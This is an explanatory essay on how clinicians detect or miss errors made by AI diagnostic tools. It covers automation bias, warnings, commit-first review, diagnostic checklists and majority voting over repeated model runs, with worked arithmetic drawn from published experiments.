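The game's payoffs show how much a visible pattern is worth. Each of the three hypothetical tools described earlier is wrong on 20 of 100 cases. If Tool A replaced Marvin, a player who knew that it fails on pacemaker patients would press the button for those 20, accept the other 80 answers and earn $3.20. With Tool B or Tool C, she would earn $3.20 on the correct answers and lose $3.20 on the wrong ones if she accepted them all. She would also earn nothing by pressing the button every time, so either tool would be worthless to her even though it is as accurate as Tool A.

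Bansal and colleagues give one reason the boundaries of a model's errors can be unclear to a person: cases that differ for the model can look identical to the person, who then can't understand why it sometimes fails. This closely matches scattered error. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how an AI performs on different subgroups of cases. This would save clinicians from discovering systematic errors one patient at a time, but it can't help with errors that don't cluster in any subgroup.

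Clinicians also get worse feedback than the players did. A final diagnosis may take weeks to emerge, and a clinician who never hears how a case ended can't learn from it.

### When unpredictable automation is easier to supervise

An older experiment seems to point the other way. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges, and they had to catch any malfunction the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant software reliability was substantially worse at noticing the software's failures.

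*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the software missed either two or seven. Half of the constant group always had the better software and half always had the worse, so both the constant and the variable groups faced an average of 4.5 missed malfunctions per block. After the fourth block, people in the variable group were catching more than 80% of these, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two or seven.

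The two sets of results are compatible because the researchers varied different things. Parasuraman's team varied how many failures occurred in each ten-minute period. Individual failures came at unpredictable intervals for all participants, and changing the software's reliability did not help anyone foresee the next one. Bansal's team varied how well an object's visible features predicted a failure.

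The tasks also required different abilities. Anyone who looked at a faulty gauge could see that its pointer had moved off centre, so success depended on looking. In Bansal's task, looking at an object for longer did not help players tell whether Marvin was right. Changes in reliability seem to have kept people watching, but they would not have helped people who could not recognise an error.

Some AI errors are easier for clinicians to notice than others. A radiologist who looks at a flagged region may see at once that the software has marked a harmless shadow. But a physician can read a plausible list of diagnoses with full attention and still not notice that the wrong disease is at the top.

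It would be perverse to make a diagnostic tool less reliable to keep clinicians alert. More usefully, the 1993 paper found that people caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not reliability varied. This suggests giving clinicians time to review AI output without other work. But the volunteers were watching for a simple visual signal, and the software missed at least one malfunction in eight, so the benefit may be smaller for a physician reviewing a subtle diagnosis.

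Parasuraman attributed the constant group's poor detection to automation complacency. Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that people often blame complacency for errors that may come from making decisions under uncertainty. A physician who has reviewed 200 correct outputs has some reason to spend less time on the next one. Spending less time may be sensible on average but still let a serious error through.

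### When errors are rare

The prevalence effect also makes rare AI errors harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists in 2013. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

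Other experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, but do not become much worse at distinguishing a target from its background. The same may be true of clinicians who rarely see an AI error.

A more accurate tool can be safer even if clinicians catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and the clinician catches 60% of the errors, leaving 20 patients with a wrong diagnosis. If a better tool is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases and she catches 40% of the errors, 6 patients are left with a wrong diagnosis.

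### Physicians given wrong advice

A clinician who pays attention may still follow the tool when it is wrong. Automation bias covers both following a bad suggestion against contrary evidence and missing something the tool did not flag, but *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. According to AHRQ, a clinician may also examine an answer less closely if it confirms what she already suspects, and a plausible suggestion may keep her from thinking of less common diseases.

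In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how wrong advice affects mammogram reading. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell further, from 80% to 20%.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a similar test with a language model. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.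 NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians in the group with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, and all six cases were equally hard, physicians in the group with flawed advice were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7).

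Many physicians therefore reached the right diagnosis despite the bad advice, though some may not have read it. The training did not fully protect participants, but all of them had completed it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians do worse with a tool that is wrong half the time than with no tool.

### Physicians given contrary evidence

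Physicians might catch more errors if they could see the results of following bad advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 105 physicians recruited online. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately found out whether the patient had recovered.

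The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups. Yet physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50, they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

Following the labels also made them look accurate. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 recoveries among the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 14 among the others, because she had treated more of the first group. She would have to compare treated patients across the two labels to expose the error.

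In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the treatment had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the treatment 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that physicians who know nothing about a disease may reasonably defer to a system they assume someone has validated. With real patients, physicians have histories, examination findings and other reasons to question a label.

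### What planted errors can show

None of these experiments used errors that a diagnostic tool had made on its own. The errors in the Vinas experiments were systematic: the labels were wrong in a consistent way that physicians could have learned. The physicians did not learn it, which is discouraging because erratic errors give them even less to learn from.

The errors in the ChatGPT trial were closer to erratic, since the physicians had no indication of which three cases had bad advice. But researchers chose those errors to be clinically significant, and half of the advice was wrong. A real tool's erratic errors may be obvious or subtle, and are usually much rarer. The trial shows what can happen when physicians receive plausible wrong advice, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would catch errors in a hospital.

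*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI errors in human-AI teams. A better test would be to collect a tool's own mistakes, sort them into systematic and erratic, and measure how many of each kind clinicians catch when the mistakes appear as often as they do in practice.

### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether it helps to tell people that an AI makes mistakes. In the study, 175 university students pretended to be clinicians and classified fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong about 10 of them, always those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

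Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those ten samples, compared with 20% for students who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for students given no information. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the assisted task. The difference between the two informed groups was not significant.

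The uninformed students estimated afterwards that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 17%, yet they had made more errors by following the AI than the other groups had. Knowing a tool's error rate is therefore not enough to catch its errors, even when they follow a pattern and anyone can see them by looking at the sample.

Warnings did not lead students to reject good advice, since the groups made similar numbers of errors on the other samples. But most of those samples were so easy that hardly anyone got them wrong. Physicians could much more easily abandon a correct answer when a case is difficult.

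In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In a third, students who received a warning and AI advice still made more errors than students who classified the samples without AI. When people can do a task well alone, removing a biased tool may work better than warning them about it.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a more specific warning with 72 physicians trained in AI. They all diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each piece of advice. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence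 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Unlike an ordinary warning, the traffic light shows the physician which answers to doubt. It was based on the average ratings of three other language models, so much of the benefit may have come from those ratings. Physicians saw both parts of the warning together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, in experts or novices. The newer results suggest that warnings can reduce it. But a general warning doesn't help a clinician judge which answers to doubt, so if the errors are erratic, it can only make her more suspicious of every answer.

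### The cost of suspicion

Clinicians who are more suspicious of an AI catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct answers. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A clinician corrects 60% of these errors, which leaves 20. She also overrides 4% of the 950 correct answers, which adds 38. After her review there are 58 errors, eight more than if she had accepted every answer.

Her review reduces the total only if:

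catch rate × number of wrong answers > wrongful-override rate × number of correct answers

The more accurate the tool, the harder this is to achieve. The table assumes that she still catches 60% of the errors.

| AI's error rate | Wrong answers in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Wrongful-override rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 15% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
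| 1% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |

If AI errors are rare, a clinician who demands strong evidence before overriding the tool will miss more of them, but she will also override fewer correct answers. If both mistakes do equal harm, some reluctance to override is sensible.

When errors follow a visible pattern, a clinician can look for them while wrongly overriding far fewer correct answers. Suppose all 50 errors fall within 100 cases that she can recognise, such as patients with pacemakers. She reviews only those 100, with the same catch and override rates, and accepts the other 900 answers. She misses 20 errors and wrongly overrides 4% of the 50 correct answers, or 2, for a total of 22 errors. At the same rates, the total is 58 when the errors are erratic.

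The rates of 60% and 4% are illustrative. The example also assumes that she replaces every error she catches with the right diagnosis. If she recognises 30 wrong answers but finds the right diagnosis for only 20 of them, 68 errors remain.

### Whether review does more good than harm

Elnaeem (2026) reviews guidance for ultrasound operators in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* and considers verification of every AI output a prerequisite for using these tools. The best argument for this is that clinicians have evidence the tool lacks. If someone labels an ultrasound view wrongly, the software can produce a confident but wrong measurement. The operator can compare it with the live image and measure again, without having to know in advance that this patient's measurement would be wrong.

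Counting all errors equally may also undervalue her review. If she accepts a wrong diagnosis of a heart attack for the man with an aortic dissection, he could die, while doubting a correct diagnosis may lead only to an unnecessary scan. In the example with 58 errors, her review prevents 30 AI errors and adds 38 wrongful overrides, so it reduces total harm if an average AI error does at least 1.27 times as much harm as an average wrongful override (38 ÷ 30). Elnaeem adds that no existing framework transfers accountability to software, so a named person must be able to answer for the result.

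The best argument against universal review is that it lets less accurate clinicians overrule a more accurate tool. In the randomised trial described earlier, GPT-4 alone scored well above the physicians who could consult it, so they often failed to benefit from its better answers. Overrides can also harm patients by causing unnecessary treatment or delay. As tools improve, the rate of wrongful overrides a hospital can tolerate falls, and clinicians may not get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones at the same pace.

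The argument against review is strongest when a physician rereads only the record that the tool used, in a field where the tool outperforms her. It is much weaker when she can examine the patient or look at an image. Trials that use written cases allow neither, so they probably underestimate what review can add. A hospital should measure how often clinicians override correct answers as well as how many errors they catch, because the catch rate alone does not reflect the downside of suspicion.

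### Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's

Another proposal is for clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the tool's answer, so that the tool can't influence their first judgment. This suits erratic errors because a disagreement between the clinician and the tool draws attention to a particular patient, whether or not the case belongs to a recognisable kind.

But a disagreement does not show who is wrong. Suppose the clinician is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 95%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, only the clinician is right in 40 and only the AI is right in 190, so the AI is right in 83% of these 230 disagreements. If the clinician always keeps her own diagnosis, 200 errors remain, compared with 50 if she always defers. A further test that settled every disagreement would leave only the 10 cases in which both were wrong, but 230 patients would need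 the test.

Vinas and colleagues note that their physicians, like most users of such systems, saw the AI's label before deciding, and that hospitals could instead ask physicians for an initial opinion before showing the label. In 2024, Agudo and colleagues compared the two orders in experiments where volunteers judged fictitious criminal defendants. Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before making their own judgment. This supports asking for an initial opinion first, though the experiments involved neither clinicians nor medical decisions.

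A 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues is closer to diagnosis. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, either seeing its findings from the start or recording their own first. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not make them slower.

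Recording a diagnosis first may therefore replace clinicians' deference to the AI with attachment to their own answers. In the example with 50 AI errors, raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would leave 10 uncorrected. But if wrongful overrides also doubled to 8%, they would add 76 errors, for a total of 86.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, tested whether it matters if the AI or the clinician gives an opinion first. The AI and each of the 70 clinicians assessed the case separately, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two assessments. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that was not significant. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, who averaged 75%. The AI was generally good and the trial planted no errors in its advice, so it did not test whether the order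 helps clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

The proposal seems most useful when a clinician can settle a disagreement with new evidence. If the physician treating the man with chest pain writes down "aortic dissection" and the tool then ranks a heart attack first, she has a reason to order a scan before giving anti-clotting drugs. If she instead writes down "heart attack", the tool's wrong answer will look like confirmation.

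## Why checklists may miss erratic errors

A clinician who records her own diagnosis first can compare it with the tool's answer, but she may still not know what to check. A checklist gives her a list of items to go through at a set moment, so that no item depends on memory alone. Airline pilots began using checklists routinely after a Boeing 299 bomber crashed in 1935 because its pilot had not released the elevator locks. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011), in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, proposed extending the idea to diagnosis.

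Checklists contain two main kinds of item. A content item names something that could be wrong, such as a disease that doctors often overlook or a known failing of an AI tool. A process item is a step to take whatever the failure might be, such as taking one's own history from the patient. A content checklist consists mostly of content items, and a process checklist mostly of process items.

Ely and colleagues gave examples of both. Their content checklist for sinus tachycardia, a fast but regular heartbeat, lists 29 possible causes, from anxiety to a rare hormone-producing tumour. It marks the causes that doctors must not miss and those they commonly miss. Their general checklist prescribes a process in which the doctor takes her own complete history, does a focused examination, forms and tests hypotheses, pauses to question her reasoning, and plans a follow-up. Another checklist, for ankle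 injuries, combines the two by listing pitfalls, such as missing an Achilles tendon rupture, alongside the physical tests that reveal them.

### The argument from unforeseeability

The argument that checklists cannot deal with erratic errors has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A content item guards against a failure that somebody foresaw.
2. Erratic errors have no stable type that anybody could foresee.
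3. Content items therefore catch erratic errors only by chance.

The first premise describes how people write checklists. Someone adds "aortic dissection" to a chest-pain list because doctors have missed it before, but the item names only the disease, not the reason they missed it. A language model might rank dissection fourth because of an unlucky random draw, or because the patient's note happened to end with the back pain. In either case, the item prompts the physician to consider dissection, even if the checklist's author knew nothing about language models.

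The second premise conflates foreseeing which patient's answer will be wrong with knowing what a wrong answer tends to look like. By definition, a clinician cannot foresee which answer will contain an erratic error, but she may know the usual signs of one. A wrong diagnosis often leaves a finding unexplained. For the man with chest pain, a heart attack is a poor explanation for severe pain that started suddenly and spread to his back. If a tool invents a test result, the record contains no matching entry. Both signs can appear whatever caused the error, so a checklist can include them.

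Some errors leave no such sign. When an image classifier misses a tumour, its output is the same as it would be for a healthy breast. If an agent never asks where the pain has spread, a heart attack may explain everything in its record. The second premise holds for these errors unless the reviewer goes back to the image or the patient.

Even if content items catch erratic errors only by chance, the chance may be good. Ely and colleagues wrote checklists for 46 complaints, aiming for each list to include the cause for at least 99% of patients with that complaint. Suppose a chest-pain list achieves this, and a tool's omissions have nothing to do with which disease the patient has. The list will then contain the missing diagnosis about 99% of the time. It could do much worse against a systematic error. If a tool regularly overlooks rare diseases, a list of common causes may omit the same diseases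 until somebody adds them.

The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. A content checklist can remind a clinician of a diagnosis that the tool has left out for no discernible reason. However, it is little help if the tool has misread a blood result, and it doesn't indicate which entry matters for a particular patient.

Ely and colleagues describe a case in which a checklist did help. A 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease was still breathless after treatment, and the checklist for breathlessness prompted a blood test and then a scan, which showed clots in her lungs. They warn that many other checklist reviews changed nothing, and many led to further tests that came back negative.

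### When the right diagnosis is not on the list

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a checklist omits the right diagnosis. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, choosing from 30 diagnostic tests. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group also wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered. The remaining students did the same with a list of 17 possible causes, which contained the right diagnosis for three of their six patients. The researchers told these students that the right diagnosis might not be on the list.

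| Condition | Correct final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Write down and rank diagnoses | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| List that includes the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| List that omits the right diagnosis | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

The list raised accuracy considerably when it included the right diagnosis. When it didn't, accuracy was six percentage points lower than in the control group, but the difference was not significant, so the experiment does not show that an incomplete list does harm.

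More worryingly, students given a list were about 10 points more confident than the control group after statistical adjustment, whether or not the list contained the right answer. A clinician who goes through a list and finds nothing may therefore trust a wrong answer more than if she had not checked. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* also found higher confidence among therapists who used checklists to diagnose mental disorders. Their accuracy improved, but they more often failed to diagnose a disorder than therapists who relied on their own judgment.

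An incomplete list can still help on average. If it contains the right diagnosis for a share p of patients, Kämmer's averages imply an accuracy of 0.75p + 0.43(1 − p), which exceeds the control group's 49% once p is above about 19%. But a clinician checking an AI tool needs to know how often the list contains the right diagnosis when the tool has missed it. That share could be much lower than p if the tool and the list miss the same diagnoses.

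The students also gave the wrong final diagnosis for a quarter of the patients whose disease was on their list. They had written down the correct disease as a possibility in 89% of those cases, so some of them considered the right answer and rejected it. A physician might reject it more readily after reading an AI tool's persuasive case for another diagnosis, but the experiment cannot show this because the students had no AI advice.

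### Prompts to think again and steps to carry out

In 2020 AHRQ judged content checklists more promising than process checklists, although process checklists seem better suited to erratic errors because nobody has to predict the failure. Most studies of process checklists had found no significant effect on accuracy. For example, a randomised trial found no benefit from SLOW, a mnemonic that prompts doctors to answer four questions about their reasoning. Kämmer's instruction to write down and rank diagnoses made no significant difference either.

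Most of these checklists prompted doctors to reflect, with items such as "What else can it be?" AHRQ points out that clinicians must then evaluate their own work without any hint of what they have missed. For example, a physician who didn't think of dissection at first may still not think of it when using the checklist.

Other process items tell people to do something specific. Sibbald and colleagues tested a checklist that takes the reader through an electrocardiogram (ECG) one measurement at a time, starting with the heart rate. By the definitions used here, it is mostly a process checklist, because the reader takes the same measurements whatever the tracing shows. AHRQ counts it as a content checklist because it supplies relevant knowledge.

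AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* describes some of the best results for checklists. In a 2013 experiment, cardiology fellows, who are doctors training as heart specialists, made an average of 0.39 errors with a checklist and 1.04 without it. But in a later experiment with residents and cardiology fellows, neither this checklist nor one aimed at mental biases made a significant difference overall.

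Researchers disagree about whether experts gain as much from checklists as novices do. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* concludes from Sibbald's earlier experiments that the relative benefit is similar at every level of expertise, while AHRQ cites studies in which novices gained more. Both could be true. If a checklist removes a quarter of each person's errors, a novice who makes eight errors avoids two, and an expert who makes four avoids one.

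Sibbald and colleagues also tested a checklist for examining the heart. Residents' accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, but only when they could gather more information while using it. The gain is small, but the condition matters for checking AI, because a clinician who only rereads an agent's summary gathers no new information.

Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues (2022), in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, found 30 articles on diagnostic checklists, but only 14 measured an effect on diagnosis. Seven reported an improvement, six reported none and one had mixed results. Studies with weaker designs were more likely to report an improvement. Four of the five before-and-after studies did, compared with two of the six randomised trials.

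The review also grouped checklists by content. Those that included concrete tasks, such as taking a history or measuring part of an ECG, reduced errors in five of seven studies. Those aimed at thinking, including lists of possible diagnoses, reduced errors in four of ten. Three studies fall into both groups. These results favour checklists with concrete tasks, but Sibbald's team ran four of the five successful studies of them, and three of those four used the ECG checklist. An ECG has a fixed set of features to inspect, unlike an open-ended diagnosis.

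Most of the studies took place in experimental settings. A 2015 study by Ely and Graber tested a differential-diagnosis checklist with primary care physicians in practice and found no significant difference. AHRQ concluded in 2020 that checklists for diagnostic reasoning were not ready for clinical use.

### What surgery can teach diagnosis

Much of the optimism about checklists comes from surgery. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item safety checklist. But in 2014, Urbach and colleagues found no significant change in deaths when they compared operations at 101 Ontario hospitals during the three months before and after each hospital introduced a surgical checklist. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%.

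Both studies compared results before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, so other changes at the hospitals could have exaggerated the benefit in the first study or hidden it in the second. Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Staff may have ticked items without properly carrying them out.

Even if surgical checklists save lives, AHRQ gives a reason to expect less from diagnostic ones. Surgical checklists prevent errors of execution, in which people have the right plan but forget part of it. The surgical list begins, for example, by confirming the patient's identity, a step staff already know they should take. Diagnostic checklists mostly target errors of planning, such as pursuing the wrong disease for lack of knowledge.

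Ely and colleagues also point out that surgical teams read their checklist aloud before the first incision, whereas a doctor usually diagnoses alone and in silence, with no natural pause to run through a list.

AI assistance weakens both objections. The clinician has a natural pause when the tool's answer arrives, and because the answer is in writing, she can compare it with the record point by point. Part of her review is then made up of tasks she knows how to do but might skip, such as opening the original ECG. Deciding what the evidence means is still as hard to put on a checklist as it was before.

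### A failing that an item can name

Content items are most useful when a tool keeps failing in the same way. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) report such a failing in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, the study of 21 models described earlier. The models did much worse on the differential diagnosis than on the final diagnosis, and the weakness persisted in newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The cases came from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work, and each model worked through every case three times, answering select-all-that-apply questions at each stage.

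This weakness is systematic because a clinician can recognise when she is asking for a differential diagnosis, so a checklist could include an item such as "If the tool listed these diagnoses before the main test results were available, add the dangerous causes of this complaint yourself."

The weakness is real, but the failure rate of more than 80% overstates it because a response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). In the researchers' regression, differential-diagnosis questions lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, while final-diagnosis questions raised it by 13.

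Rao and colleagues think models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate alone cannot establish this, because leaving out a correct diagnosis and adding an incorrect one count as the same mistake. The difference matters for a checklist because a clinician should add the missing diagnosis in the first case and remove the incorrect one in the second.

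The researchers also left the optional reasoning settings and web search off, so the models might do better in normal use. But the cases are public, and any models that had seen them in training would have had an advantage. Any checklist item based on these results would need review when a hospital changes its tool.

The item also has a more basic limit, which is that it warns about a kind of question and not about a particular answer. Rao and colleagues describe performance as consistent because each model's average score changed little between runs. But individual answers can change while the average stays level, as D'Amario and colleagues found with their two prompts. Some of the models' failures on the differential diagnosis may therefore be errors that appear in some runs and not others. A clinician who knows that the tool's lists are often incomplete still doesn't know whether a particular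 list is missing a dissection.

### Two checklists for using AI

Two recent papers give clinicians lists of things to do or ask when they use AI. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* (Barish, Auerbach and Ranji, 2026) is for hospital doctors who consult a language model about a patient. The five Rs are the right task, right model, right input, "review and reconcile" and "reflect on reasoning". The main items divide as follows.

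| What the clinician should do | Kind of item | Possible help with an erratic error |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid language models in emergencies and for drug doses, drug interactions or hospital rules | Content | None in the cases where she does use the model |
| Choose a reasoning model for complex diagnoses and a literature tool for factual questions | Content | May make errors less frequent, but doesn't reveal them |
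| Summarise the case herself before asking | Process | Gives her a list of findings to compare with the answer |
| Ask for features that support and refute each diagnosis | Process | May expose a finding that doesn't fit |
| Check specific claims against a trusted reference | Process | Exposes false medical claims, but not false facts about the patient |
| If the model agrees with her, ask it to argue against her leading diagnosis | Process | May raise an alternative that neither had considered |
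| Spend 60 seconds comparing her reasoning with the model's | Process | Uncertain, because similar prompts to reflect have mostly failed in trials |

Most of these items are processes, which is encouraging, but several rely on the model to criticise its own answer, and that criticism can also be wrong. The biggest gap is that checking claims against a reference won't reveal a misreported blood result. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* covers this by requiring clinicians to check a model's case summaries against the clinical record. It also suggests telling the model to state when evidence is weak. That may be less useful, since Alkaeed and colleagues found that models' confidence often stayed much the same when rewording changed their answer.

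Barish and colleagues also consider language models excellent at producing differential diagnoses, especially in complex cases, but the models in Rao's study did worst at differential diagnosis. The two views are easier to reconcile if a physician uses the model only to extend a list she has already made, because even an incomplete list from the model can contain a disease she overlooked. But hospital staff would get quite different advice from a content item based only on Barish's paper than from one based only on Rao's.

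Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, offer a more general list of seven questions, which clinicians can put to any AI product:

1. Which clinical decision should the tool improve?
2. Did the developers study patients like mine?
3. What did the model predict, and how did they define the right answer?
4. What is the comparator?
5. How does it perform on outcomes that matter?
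6. What happens when it is wrong?
7. Who is accountable when it fails?

The framework is meant to help clinicians decide whether to trust a tool for a specific patient. But almost all of its questions are about the tool, so the answers will be the same for every patient of a given kind. The content item on whether the developers studied similar patients can expose a systematic weakness, such as poor performance on dark skin. The questions about comparators and outcomes concern average performance. A tool could do well on all these questions and still make an erratic error on the next patient.

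Unlike the others, the last two questions apply to any error, foreseen or not. They make a hospital consider in advance who would be harmed and who would have to respond, but they won't help a clinician notice an error.

Neither paper reports testing its list. Barish and colleagues illustrate theirs with the case of a woman whose oxygen needs kept rising despite treatment for pneumonia and heart failure. A language model suggested that her chemotherapy drug had damaged her lungs, and she improved after she was given a steroid. One successful case cannot show how often the list would help or mislead a doctor.

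### Steps that need no forecast

A short process checklist for reviewing a tool's diagnosis could consist of five steps:

1. Compare each finding that the answer relies on with its source, such as the original ECG or blood result.
2. Ask the patient to describe the main symptom, and note anything missing from the tool's record.
3. Write down every important finding that the leading diagnosis does not explain.
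4. Name the most dangerous alternative and the test that would distinguish it from the leading diagnosis.
5. If nobody has done that test, decide whether to do it before starting any treatment that would be harmful if the alternative were true.

Suppose the physician treating the 61-year-old man gets the list that puts heart attack first. The ECG and blood result in the answer match the record, so checking them reveals no error. She then writes down that a heart attack poorly explains the sudden onset and the pain in his back. The most dangerous alternative is an aortic dissection, and a CT scan of the aorta would distinguish the two. She orders the scan urgently, because a delay would harm him in either case, and withholds the anti-clotting drugs until she has the result.

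If an agent had left the back pain out of its record, she would have learned about it by asking the patient. She doesn't need to know whether the error came from random sampling, the wording of the note or something peculiar to this case, but she does need to know that dissection is a dangerous cause of chest pain, and a content checklist could remind her. The two kinds of checklist therefore work best together, because the process step prompts her to look for an alternative and the content list supplies candidates.

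These steps would also raise false alarms, because real patients often have findings that the correct diagnosis does not explain. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and 60% of the wrong answers leave an important finding unexplained, compared with 10% of the correct ones. If the clinician notices 80% of these findings, she would question 24 wrong answers (50 × 0.6 × 0.8) and 76 correct ones (950 × 0.1 × 0.8), and miss the other 26 errors. Because about three-quarters of her doubts would be unfounded, she should usually ask another question or take a second look before ordering an expensive test. At one minute per case, the checklist would take nearly 17 hours for 1,000 patients.

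None of the studies above tested this set of steps, or any checklist, against a diagnostic tool's own errors. Going back to the source has the best indirect support, since the heart-examination checklist helped only when residents could gather more information. The evidence is less encouraging for writing down unexplained findings and naming a dangerous alternative. Doctors were no more accurate when they used the SLOW mnemonic to consider whether all the data fit together and what the worst case might be. Requiring a written finding and a named test is more specific than asking a doctor to think again, but it would take a trial to show whether it is specific enough to help.

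## Repeating the question and asking a second model

A checklist takes up a clinician's time on every patient, but software can ask a tool the same question five times while she does something else. If the question has one right answer and the runs disagree, at least one run is wrong. She can therefore learn of an error in a particular patient's case without anyone having to predict which kinds of case the tool gets wrong. Combining the answers can also correct some errors before she sees them.

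### What a majority vote can correct

Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question, and each run has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority of five runs is wrong when three, four or five of them are wrong:

(10 × 0.2³ × 0.8²) + (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.058

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways that three or four of the five runs can go wrong. Voting across five runs therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. Three runs would cut it to 10.4%, and eleven would cut it to 1.2%.

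These figures apply to Tool B, whose errors vary from run to run. Tool C makes the same mistakes on every run, so asking it five times leaves its error rate at 20%.

Many real tools probably make both kinds of error. Suppose a tool is always wrong on 10% of cases and has a one-in-nine chance of being wrong each time it runs on any other case. A single run is again wrong 20% of the time. Taking the majority answer from five runs lowers the error rate to 11%, but adding more runs cannot lower it below 10%.

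Voting can also make things worse, because it favours the tool's most common answer whether or not it is right. If the tool is wrong about a patient on 60% of runs, the majority answer from five runs is wrong 68% of the time. The language model in the chest-pain example named a heart attack on 60% of runs, so a vote would miss the man's aortic dissection more often than a single run would.

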